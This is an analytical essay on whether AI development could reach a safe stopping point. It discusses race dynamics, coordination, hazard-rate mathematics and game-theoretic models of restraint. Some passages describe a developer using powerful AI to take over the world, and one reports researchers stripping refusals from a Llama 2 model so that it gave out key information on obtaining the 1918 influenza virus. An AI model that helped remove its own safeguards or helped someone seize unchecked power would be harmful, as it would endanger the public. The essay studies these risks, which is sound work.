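# Whether AI development could reach a safe stopping point

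## What a safe stopping point would be

A safe stopping point is a level of AI development after which nobody builds a more dangerous design, or after which no design that people build can cause a catastrophe. The idea comes from research on the risks of advanced AI, much of which is about how to make one powerful system safe. A stopping point is broader, because it concerns everything that anyone builds afterwards.

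Suppose a laboratory has trained a powerful system and, after long testing, has good grounds to trust it. A competitor with similar chips and staff could train a stronger system that would bring in customers or a military advantage, but it has no method for making that system trustworthy. The laboratory's success would not by itself stop the competitor. A law, a treaty, a shortage of chips, or the competitor's fear of what its own system would do might stop it, and the laboratory's success may help to bring one of these about.

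### The terms

Alignment means making an AI system try to do what its users or developers intend. A misaligned system told to reduce customer complaints might disable the complaint form instead of looking for the faults that customers complain about. Arbital's *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, an essay on a reference site for mathematics and AI alignment, crudely measures safety as the share of a system's output that the user can expect to keep, with the rest going to ends the user did not choose. A trading system that earns $100 million and diverts $10 million to such ends would score 0.9. According to the essay, many futurists expect real systems to score very near 0 or very near 1.

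Capability is what a system can do, whatever its aims. For example, the skill of finding flaws in a web browser can be used to repair them or to exploit them. One common measure of capability is the time horizon, which METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, explains as the amount of human labour a model can replace with a 50% success rate. METR estimated a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20 hours.

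There are other reasons to treat such figures with care. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has a true scale, on which each extra unit means the same amount of improvement, as each extra degree Celsius means the same rise in temperature. Ordinary work is also messier than test tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates from company data that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 and 33 times higher, respectively. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the institute's standard for an employee. These doubts affect estimates of how soon a dangerous system could appear, but not the question of what would stop someone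 from building it.

Compute is the processing used to train or run an AI system. Training compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 3,200 years on one chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, and about four months on ten thousand such chips, so training the strongest models takes large data centres. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks this gives governments leverage, because the chips come from a very specific supply chain that they can reach. Algorithmic progress weakens that leverage, because better methods reach the same capability with less compute.

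The frontier is the most capable AI systems at a given time and the developers who build them. In November 2026 it included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

The alignment tax is the added cost, lost speed or lost performance a developer accepts by choosing the safe design over the best unsafe one. If the best unsafe system does a job for $90 and the safe one does it for $100, the safe system is 90% efficient in Arbital's sense. The tax can also be a delay, as when one company tests for six months while another sells. The essay's guess is that society has a good chance of handling a 10% gap between safe and unsafe systems and a poor chance of handling a tenfold one.

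Coordination is any arrangement, from informal norms to treaties, by which several actors hold back from what each could do alone. It can be as weak as engineers preferring to work for careful projects, which makes things slightly harder for careless ones, or as strong as states jointly restricting the use of unsafe AI. The need for coordination depends on the tax. If a system is both safe and as efficient as any alternative, hardly anybody gains by choosing another, and the essay concludes that the most serious concerns are then met however badly society coordinates. If the most efficient system is unsafe, someone may have to keep people from using it.

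That argument has a gap, because profit is only one of the reasons the essay lists for choosing an unsafe system. Some people may share such a system's aims, or value the spread of intelligence for its own sake, and a tax of zero would not persuade them to choose a safe one. The tax may also be zero for today's designs but large for the next ones.

### Three ways development could become safe for good

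A held limit is a stopping point at which some actors could build more dangerous systems but none does. Suppose that every state with large data centres agrees to cap the compute used in any training run, and that inspectors check compliance. Some actors would still know how to go further and would still stand to gain from it, so the limit would last only as long as the agreement and inspections did.

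Carlsmith discusses capability restraint, the deliberate slowing, limiting or steering of more capable AI, and distinguishes what one actor can do alone from what requires several. A developer who is ahead can use the lead to do safety work, which he calls burning a lead, but only for as long as the lead lasts. A developer can also drop out of the race, but those who stay in it still pose the same risk. A limit therefore holds only if it covers every actor who could exceed it. Carlsmith is comparatively hopeful that a national government could impose one on its own companies. He thinks a limit between states would be much harder to achieve, because no world body has the authority over states that a state has over firms, and creating one would concentrate power in a way that carries its own dangers.

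Exhaustion means that nothing more dangerous remains to be discovered. In noughts and crosses, for example, once a program plays perfectly, nobody can write a stronger one, so the competition to do so ends without anyone having to agree to stop. AI development might reach a similar ceiling if more intelligence eventually stopped increasing what a system could do in the world.

A ceiling on capability would not be enough, though. Someone could retrain a copy of a trusted system to serve a terrorist group, making it far more dangerous but no more capable. Developers might also come across dangerous designs before anyone found the ceiling. The ceiling would be hard to recognise too, since a score can stop rising because the test has run out of hard questions. Current evidence points away from a plateau. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving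 rapidly*, conclude from METR's own evaluations that the abilities most useful for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

Under protection, people still build dangerous systems, but the systems cannot do serious harm. Computer viruses are a rough parallel. People write new ones all the time, and filters and repairs stop most of them. In 2026 AI companies took steps in this direction with their own models. Google gave cyber defenders first access to Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that in testing the model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. Once the browser's makers repair a flaw, attackers can no longer use it, however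 capable their AI is.

Software is the favourable case, however, because a repair is easy to copy and can reach millions of machines within days. Nobody can protect people against a new pathogen that quickly, and protection would have to cover every route to catastrophe. It would also depend on who gets the strong model first. In these two cases, defenders had the advantage because the companies that built the models chose to give them access first.

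The existence of the trusted system in the opening case does not bring about any of these endings. The competitor still has its chips and its reasons to use them, so no limit holds. It can still reach a stronger design, so the field is not exhausted. And the trusted system's good behaviour does not protect a power grid from somebody else's system. The owner could use the trusted system to pursue any of the three endings, by having it look for ways to align stronger designs, repair software, or help inspectors check an agreement. Each of these projects would take time and could fail, and the competitor's training run would continue in the meantime.

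One objection is that a first success might be decisive if development went fast enough. Arbital considers a jump from unremarkable to radically superhuman AI within days or weeks, in which the first developer could take over the world before anyone caught up. The essay grants that this would make the social side of the problem easy, even if the safe system were quite inefficient. But it describes the scenario as unlikely, and adds that the inefficiency would become a problem if rivals were close behind. Even in this scenario, a single actor would have to hold the limit in place. The first success would be decisive because it gave the developer control over everyone else, and a developer with an untrustworthy system might try to gain the same control.

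### What a binding constraint is

A binding constraint is the factor whose improvement would now reduce risk most. For example, a delivery firm might pay its drivers a bonus to remove their vans' heavy, mediocre brakes and carry more parcels. If engineers then invented brakes that stop a van in half the distance, accidents would not fall, because the drivers would remove those too. The bonus is the binding constraint. If the firm abolishes it, brake quality begins to matter again, and engineering may become the binding constraint.

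Let *p* be the chance that a reliable safety method exists, and *q* the chance that everyone who matters uses it if it exists. Safety requires both, so its probability is *p* × *q*. If, for illustration, *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.3, the probability of safety is 0.27. Raising *p* by 0.1 would make a reliable method certain but increase the probability of safety only to 0.30, while raising *q* by 0.1 would increase it to 0.36. The same improvement helps more when it is made to the lower factor, which in this example is use.

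The two factors are not fully separate, which complicates any claim that AI safety is now only a matter of coordination. If the engineers made brakes that weighed nothing, drivers would gain no space by removing them and the bonus would serve no purpose. Similarly, technical work that lowers the alignment tax raises *q* as well as *p*. For this reason, Arbital's essay says that technical strength can make up for social weakness, and vice versa. Carlsmith likewise supports a large effort on restraint but rejects the view that safety researchers should nearly abandon technical work to promote it. Even with perfect coordination, somebody would have to work out how to make the next system safe, or the limit would have to be permanent.

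### Where AI stands in late 2026

Capability is rising fast, and several companies are close to the front. Epoch AI combines each model's results on many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. By a rule of thumb that Naam reports, the time horizon at 80% success doubles with every five points, which would mean a doubling roughly every four months. In METR's original series, the horizon at 50% success doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 (METR, 2026). Progress on real research is less dramatic. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' unaided success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, with humans still central to the work. AI may already be speeding up its own development at Anthropic, but outsiders can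 check little of the case for this, because the company redacted most of the evidence that mattered most to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Epoch's table from the start of September shows nine developers with a model within 10.5 points of the best, which is about nine months of progress at the current pace. Five are American (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI) and four are Chinese (Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai).

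Leads at the top are shorter than that. In early November, Tom's Hardware reported that Google's newest model was one point ahead of Anthropic's and two ahead of OpenAI's on a rival index from Artificial Analysis. Within weeks, Anthropic had retaken first place. The gap between countries is wider. Epoch AI found in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and always by at least four. Published scores leave out anything companies keep private, so the true gaps may differ. But based on these figures, a leading American company that stopped alone to use its lead to work on safety could expect an American rival to catch up within weeks and a Chinese one within a year.

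## The argument that the pressure never ends

A company that stops alone can expect a rival to overtake it within weeks. A much stronger claim is that no stop of any kind can last, because the reasons for building the next system never go away. Set out in full, the argument for this claim has five premises:

1. Stronger designs remain possible, however strong the best existing system is.
2. A stronger design pays whoever has it, in money, military power or prestige.
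3. Making that design safe costs something, so an actor who skips the work gets more for less.
4. Several actors can build it.
5. Nobody can stop all of them.

If all five stay true, someone will eventually build a more dangerous system. If the world survives that system, the same situation recurs at a higher level of danger, so catastrophe seems to be a matter of time.

If stronger designs always remain possible, development will not stop because there is nothing left to improve. If those designs always benefit their developers, it will not stop because developers lack a reason to continue. If safety always brings some disadvantage, developers will not all choose the safe design simply because it is also the best one. When several actors can build, one careful developer cannot keep a limit in place by holding back, and if nobody can stop them all, a law or treaty cannot keep it in place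 either.

Even if all five premises are true, protection is still possible as long as defences keep up. The argument therefore needs a further premise, that defences will sometimes fail against what people build. Each premise also has to hold permanently, and evidence from 2026 that several developers are close to the frontier can't establish that several always will be.

### Yudkowsky's deadline

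The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a blunt version of the argument in 2022, in a numbered list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as able as people across most intellectual work, would kill everyone. His fourth point is that the world cannot simply decide not to build AGI, because the chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. He guessed that two years after the leading actor became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. If every large actor held back, he argued, they would only postpone the danger, because ever weaker actors would become able to build AGI unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely, everywhere.

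His fifth point is that building a weak, safe system is not enough. A sponge is perfectly safe, he remarks, but building one does not keep another company from destroying the world six months later. He concludes in his sixth point that somebody must use a powerful AI to prevent everyone else from building a dangerous one.

The guess about how fast rivals follow looks reasonable, given how short the leads between developers are. But none of those developers' models could destroy the world, and the last steps towards one that could may be harder to copy. The remark about chips is weaker, because governments could restrict the supply of the specialised chips that frontier training needs, so the deadline depends partly on what they do. Yudkowsky would answer that algorithmic progress keeps reducing the number of chips required.

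Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, argues that success in alignment would not break the pattern. He thinks that if people can build aligned superintelligent systems, they will almost certainly build dangerous unaligned ones too, because the know-how is much the same and gets cheaper to use. GPT-3 seemed huge and very expensive in 2020, but four years later many freely available models were far better, and some were fairly cheap to train. Nielsen also describes an exercise by the biologist Kevin Esvelt's group, in which participants made openly malicious requests to two versions of Meta's Llama 2 model to try to learn how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The ordinary version typically refused, but a version the group had retrained to remove its refusals gave some participants nearly all the key information. Nielsen grants that they could have found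 it elsewhere, if more slowly, but the exercise shows how little it can cost to make a fairly safe system unsafe once its files are public.

Nielsen argues that a civilisation has to solve alignment, in the broad sense, over and over. Even a society of machines that had replaced humanity would face the problem, since nothing would obviously prevent the machines from turning on one another.

### Bostrom's urn

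In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom makes a more general argument about all technology. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey balls are inventions that do some harm, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

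His main illustration is an imagined history in which nuclear weapons turned out to be easy to make. A real bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. In the imagined history, a battery, a piece of metal and some glass would have been enough. A government could have closed physics departments, but students would have worked out the secret, and scientists abroad would have discovered it independently. Confiscating the world's glass would have been no easier than suppressing the knowledge. With millions of people able to destroy a city, some would have done it.

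The hypothesis itself is that if technological development continues, people will at some point attain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

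- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make serious illegal acts virtually impossible.
- The world has no dependable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly where national security is at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many pursue their own interests, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Yudkowsky treats the lack of anyone who can stop all builders as close to a fixed fact, while Bostrom treats it as a feature of present institutions. Bostrom lists four ways to make a vulnerable world stable: restrict technological development, change people's motives, establish extremely effective policing, or establish effective global governance. He expects little from changing motives. If a technology lets any individual cause mass destruction, halving the number of people who want to might cut the risk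 by only 5% or 10%, because a handful would be enough. He also thinks half of the world's people might take a collectively ruinous action for a private gain of perhaps less than 1% of their income. If AI developers respond to incentives in a similar way, even a small alignment tax could keep dangerous designs in use. But his figure is a guess about individuals acting freely, and a state can watch a few large companies far more easily than billions of people.

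Bostrom also considers the possibility that defences fail permanently. Destruction might keep its advantage over defence even at technological maturity, when people have developed nearly every possible capability. The world would then remain vulnerable for as long as the default condition lasted. He leaves open whether the whole hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody could reasonably be confident that it is false.

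### What the hazard rate would have to do

Whether catastrophe is only a matter of time depends on how the risk changes from year to year. Let *h*ₜ be the hazard rate in year *t*, which is the probability of a catastrophe in that year if none has happened before it. The probability of surviving the first *T* years is the product of the yearly chances of survival:

*S*(*T*) = (1 − *h*₁) × (1 − *h*₂) × … × (1 − *h*_T)

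Here are four invented hazard rates and the survival they lead to.

| Hazard rate | Survival after 100 years | After 1,000 years | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 37% | 0.004% | 0 |
| 2% at first, falling by a tenth each year | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| 2% at first, with the excess over 0.1% falling by a tenth each year | 75% | 30% | 0 |
| 2% divided by the number of the year (2%, 1%, 0.67%, …) | 90% | 86% | 0 |

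The second case starts with twice the hazard of the first but still leaves an 82% chance of surviving forever, because its yearly hazards add up to a finite number. They begin at 2%, 1.8% and 1.62%, and the full series sums to 20%.

The general rule is that long-run survival stays above zero only if the hazards have a finite sum. To see why, note that 1 − *h* is never larger than e^(−*h*), so the probability of survival is never larger than e raised to minus the sum of the hazards. If that sum grows without limit, survival goes to zero. If the sum is finite, the hazards after some year add up to less than one half. The chance of a catastrophe after that year cannot exceed their sum, so at least half of the survival probability left at that point remains for good. (This assumes that no single year brings certain catastrophe.)

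A hazard can therefore fall every year and still make catastrophe certain eventually, as in the last two rows of the table. With a floor of 0.1%, the chance of survival is down to 30% after a thousand years, but when the hazard is 2% divided by the number of the year, it is still about 75% after a million years. For planning over the next few centuries, a floor is therefore a greater concern than whether catastrophe is certain in the limit.

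The five premises do not establish which row the world is in. Pressure affects how often somebody builds a stronger system, but the hazard also depends on how likely that system is to be dangerous and how likely defences are to fail against it. Suppose that somebody builds a stronger system every year for ever, and that the chance of its causing a catastrophe starts at 2% and falls by a tenth each year as engineers learn from earlier systems. The pressure never ends, yet the chance of permanent survival is 82%. The argument's conclusion follows only if the hazard does not fall fast enough, and "there is always some pressure" does not establish that.

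The hazard may instead rise. If ten developers each have an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is about 1%. With a hundred developers, it is about 9.5%. Cheaper training could increase the number of developers this way, as Yudkowsky and Nielsen expect. But Nielsen also points out that violence between people has declined over the past four centuries, while technology gave individuals far more power to do harm. A common explanation is that norms and institutions improved even faster. That record is encouraging about gradual dangers, but less so about one that could end civilisation the first time it went wrong, because nobody would be left to learn from it.

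Nobody knows the true path of the hazard. If the second row of the table is as likely as the first, the chance of permanent survival is half of 82%, or 41%. To show that catastrophe is certain, someone would have to rule out every path on which the hazard falls quickly.

### State risks and step risks

A state risk is one that people face for as long as they remain in some condition, so it grows with time. For example, a large asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2130 than by 2030. A step risk is one that people face once, when they move into a new condition. The distinction seems to have originated in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, according to the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, which gives AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk. *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading guide, reports that in the book Bostrom judges the risk of waiting in a world without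 advanced AI to be low compared with the risk of building it.

The endless-pressure argument treats AI development as a series of steps, each a stronger design with its own risk, so the total risk depends on the number of steps. Suppose there are ten large steps, each with a 3% risk of catastrophe. The chance of getting through all ten is 0.97^10, or about 74%. If the tenth step brings development to technological maturity, there are no further steps, and the total danger from new designs is limited. Exhausting the possible new designs would therefore help even if people never learned to cooperate, because the remaining pressure could not produce any more of them.

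Delay reduces a step risk only if people use the time to make the next step safer. Taking the ten steps in ten years means a hazard of 3% a year, and spreading them over a century lowers the average to about 0.3%, but the total risk is the same. Time spent in a dangerous state is different, because every extra year adds to the total.

Running out of possible improvements would not remove a state risk left by the last step. The invention of nuclear weapons was a transition, but it created a lasting danger that varies with relations between countries. The strongest possible AI designs might similarly remain available to anyone who wanted to misuse them. The total danger is finite only if defences or institutions also reduce this remaining danger towards zero fast enough to satisfy the rule about sums.

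### Would a time of perils end?

Many people who think the risk of human extinction is high now also think it will soon fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan called the dangerous period the time of perils. It begins when a civilisation acquires the technology to destroy itself and ends, if the civilisation survives, when it learns to limit the use of that technology. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), David Thorstad doubts that anyone has given good reasons to expect such an end.

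Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, starts from a simple model in which the risk of extinction is a constant *r* per century. The expected value of the future is then (1 − *r*)/*r* times the value of one century, which comes to four centuries at a risk of 20% and 999 centuries at 0.1%. At either level, removing this century's risk entirely adds the value of only one century, because the full risk returns in the next. Similarly, making the first powerful AI system safe would add rather little value if equally dangerous successors kept coming.

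Safety work now is worth far more if the danger ends, but only if it ends soon and the later risk is very low. Thorstad calculates that if the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.1% a century afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries of human survival. If the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, the same cut is worth 2.8 centuries, and if it lasts fifty, only about 0.1, because humanity would almost certainly not reach the safe period anyway.

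Thorstad examines three reasons to expect this and finds each too weak. One is that humanity will grow wiser. Thorstad replies that better institutions would help only moderately. If all countries united, humanity's survival would matter at most about twenty times as much to those in power as it does now to the government of a country with 5% of the world's people, but the pessimist needs an improvement of several orders of magnitude. Another reason is that settling space would protect people against asteroids and volcanoes. But the philosopher Toby Ord puts the natural risk over the next century at one in ten thousand and the total risk at one in six, and a hostile superintelligence that had conquered the Earth would be unlikely to spare a colony on Mars. Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, criticises Thorstad's treatment of space but shares the underlying worry.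 He suspects that humanity will not last in the long run unless something fundamentally changes its situation.

The third reason is economic, and Thorstad considers it among the best. In a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, people who grow richer gain less from additional consumption and have more to lose, so they put more of their resources into safety. Risk rises at first and then falls exponentially towards zero, which would satisfy the rule about sums. Thorstad objects that the model makes consumption the source of risk, whereas the dangers that worry pessimists most come from technology. Safety research can itself be dangerous, since a method for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could also steer one towards it. The result also depends on society spending the best possible amount on safety, but each country would prefer to leave the expense to others. A commenter in the discussion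 *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, who had not checked the mathematics, suggests that the result comes from assuming that safety research reduces risk exponentially and does so fast enough. Together, these assumptions are close to the model's conclusion that risk falls exponentially towards zero.

These objections show that nobody has established a sharp fall in risk, but not that the risk will stay high. Thorstad also argues more generally that future technology will be more powerful and could therefore be more dangerous, which assumes that risk depends on how advanced technology is. If much of the risk comes instead from the move from one level of technology to the next, it will decline once there are no more advances to make or people learn to make them more safely.

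The best reply is that AI might end the time of perils by putting civilisation under a singleton, a single decision-making authority able to prevent any rival from acting against it at the highest level. Thorstad expressly sets this possibility aside. A singleton would address the cause of the pressure directly, because there would no longer be several independent builders and it could stop anyone who tried to become one. Thorstad considers uniting all countries, but he counts only how much more a united government would care about humanity's survival, not its power to end the competition between builders. His doubts about unity therefore do not answer this reply.

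The reply establishes only that a sharp fall is possible. According to *Superintelligence 8*, another part of the reading guide, Bostrom's version concerns a *wise* singleton, which has no opponents and is also patient and alert to existential risks. Eliminating its rivals would not make an authority wise. If it ended all competition but had a 0.1% chance each year of making a fatal mistake, humanity would have a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years.

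## Why competing developers accept more risk than they want

The danger of a new system depends partly on how carefully its developer worked, and competition can discourage careful work because a slower developer may fall behind. A company that would test for a year if it had no rivals may test for only three months if a rival is close, and the rival may do the same. Both then take a greater risk than either would have chosen if it could have decided for both.

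### A race to build the first AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model to work out how much risk competing developers could end up taking. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Precautions slow a team down, so a less capable team can still win by taking fewer of them.

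A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is the teams' enmity. When *e* is 0, teams do not care who wins, and when it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. If μ is large, capability mostly decides the race, but if it is small, a team can easily make up for low capability by cutting precautions.

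Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Armstrong and his co-authors thought this was close to the position of AI researchers at the time, who knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be. All *n* teams then choose the same level of safety, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning in a rival's place is worth *s* × *e*, because the AI works with probability *s* either way and the team gains *e* if it is the one that built it. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

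*s* × *e*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*en*)

That level is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own safety. The risk of disaster is then 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*.

With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. Each team wins half the time, and the winner's AI is safe half the time, so each team's expected payoff is 0.25. If both chose complete safety, each would still win half the time, and its expected payoff would be 0.5. Giving up precautions gains neither team an advantage, because both give up the same amount.

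Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. For μ = 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
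| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In the model, the risk rises with more teams, more enmity and, more surprisingly, more knowledge of the teams' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, as does a leader that can see a rival close behind. When everyone's capability is public, the leader always wins, and it sets its safety at its lead over the second team divided by the level of enmity, *e*. With full enmity (*e* = 1) and a lead of 0.1, safety is 0.1 and the risk of disaster is 90%. Today's top AI companies are only weeks apart, which looks like a dangerously small lead, although nobody knows how to convert weeks into the model's units.

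Extra teams can also make the race safer if capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. With μ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 3.0% for two teams and 1.3% for five. Only weak teams cut precautions in this case, and the winner is less likely to be weak with five teams than with two.

The authors suggest merging teams, building trust between them, and favouring lines of research in which risk-taking brings little advantage. Their advice on information is less clear, because secrecy can reduce the pressure to hurry but also hinder the trust that an agreement requires.

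The model leaves out regulators, courts and customers, and it simplifies the race itself. The race happens once, the first AI settles everything, all teams are equally hostile to one another, and each team knows exactly how much risk it is taking. In the model, any team can also achieve complete safety by going more slowly, so a reliable safety method exists from the start and the only problem is getting teams to use it.

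Other models drop some of these assumptions but make their own. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has two identical players who learn about safety at a fixed rate, however much they spend on it. In response to a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow frontier AI development, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) lets two firms pause during the race. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the risk depends on how far the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of it. In one pattern of play, a firm that is behind always races, while the leader goes a certain distance beyond the safety research and then waits for either the research or the rival to catch up. If the firms are level, both pause unless they are too far beyond the safety research, in which case both race. Even selfish competitors may therefore pause, but under certain conditions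 on the risk and on how heavily the firms discount the future, the only equilibrium is for both to race forever.

### When restraint can answer restraint

Carlsmith thinks people are too quick to assume that holding back is always a losing move. He imagines two countries, A and B. If A builds superintelligence alone, it expects a 50% chance of human extinction and otherwise a world order led by A. If B builds it, A expects a 60% chance of extinction and otherwise an order led by B. If neither rushes, the risk of extinction falls to 10%, and the resulting order is somewhere between the two.

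Carlsmith does not put values on these outcomes, but adding illustrative ones shows what the example depends on. Suppose that extinction is worth 0 to A, its own order 1, B's order *r*, and a shared order the midpoint, (1 + *r*)/2. Suppose also that each country has an even chance of winning if both rush.

| A | B | A's expected payoff | If *r* = 0 | If *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 0.9 × (1 + *r*)/2 | 0.45 | 0.675 |
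| Rushes | Holds back | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Holds back | Rushes | 0.4*r* | 0 | 0.2 |
| Rushes | Rushes | 0.25 + 0.2*r* | 0.25 | 0.35 |

Assume that B values the outcomes the same way, with the roles reversed. If *r* is 0, each country regards its rival's victory as no better than extinction. A then does better by rushing, whether B holds back (0.5 against 0.45) or rushes (0.25 against 0). The same is true for B, so both rush and each get 0.25, although each would get 0.45 if both held back. This situation is called a prisoner's dilemma.

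If *r* is 0.5, A should still rush if B rushes. But if B holds back, A now gets 0.675 by holding back too and only 0.5 by rushing. This is a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag together or each catch a hare alone, so each should go after the stag only if the other will. The situation is stable if both countries rush or both hold back, because neither gains by changing course alone.

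The best choice changes where 0.9 × (1 + *r*)/2 equals 0.5, at an *r* of about 0.11. Below that, rushing is always better, and above it, restraint is the best response to restraint. Restraint can therefore be the best response to a restrained rival even if a country thinks surviving under its rival's order is worth only an eighth as much as surviving under its own. Each country believes itself to be the safer builder, which cannot be true of both, but this matters little because the threshold would be the same if the risk were 50% whoever built first.

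A stag hunt can still end badly, because each side has to trust the other. At an *r* of 0.5, A should hold back only if it thinks B is at least 46% likely to do so, and at an *r* of 0.2 that threshold rises to 84%. A false belief that the rival is rushing can therefore start a race that neither side wanted. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) worry that this could happen between the United States and China. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, they argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, while a US congressional commission has recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence first. If they are right about China, American haste could provoke China into racing.

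The result also depends on what each side believes about the danger. If A puts the risk of its own rush at 20% instead of 50%, it will hold back when the other side does only if *r* is above 0.78. If A thinks rushing is no more dangerous than holding back, it gains nothing from mutual restraint and has no reason to sign an agreement. Carlsmith grants that such an actor would make the situation worse than in either game, because it would rush regardless of what others did.

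Under other assumptions, the situation is better than a stag hunt. If both countries rush and their systems fail independently, humanity survives only if both systems are safe, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. A's payoff when both rush then falls to 0.1 × (1 + *r*), so A does better by holding back, even if B rushes, whenever *r* is above one third. Carlsmith also mentions this possibility.

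No single game therefore describes all AI competition. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of tests of how language models choose in strategic situations, classes races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts. The table suggests that a race for capability can be either, depending on how much each side fears the other's victory and how much it fears the technology. A treaty might change the payoffs, but in a stag hunt, credible evidence that the other side is holding back could alone be enough to persuade a side to do the same.

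### What people did in a race experiment

These models assume that players work out their best moves. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on what people actually do. Participants were paired online, and each was asked to act for a company in a technology race. The analysis covers the choices of 338 of the 471 people recruited.

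In every round, both participants chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half. Two Safe choices earned 1 unit each and two Unsafe choices earned 2 each. If the choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. A winner could then lose all their earnings from the race. The probability of this was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

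In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, two players who always choose Safe can expect 59 units each. A player who chooses Unsafe just once, against someone who never does, takes the whole prize at a risk of under 7% and can expect about 103 units. Each player is therefore tempted to choose Unsafe, but if both always do, each can expect only 27 units. The dilemma was much weaker in the 10% group, because two players who always chose Unsafe could expect 61 units each, slightly more than if they had always chosen Safe.

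The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that a person's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Participants chose Unsafe 56.4% of the time in the 90% group and 55.8% in the 60% group. The share was 64.0% in the 10% group, which the researchers added after seeing how people behaved in the other two.

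The main findings come from later, exploratory analysis. The odds that a participant would choose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high after a rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round as after a rival had chosen Safe. A participant with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after a rival's Safe choice would therefore have about a 70% chance after an Unsafe one. In a more detailed model, the odds were about 1.8 times as high for participants who had just chosen Safe themselves. But in the researchers' planned analysis, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, they were only 1.3 times as high, just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). Some of the apparent response to rivals may therefore reflect differences between pairs.

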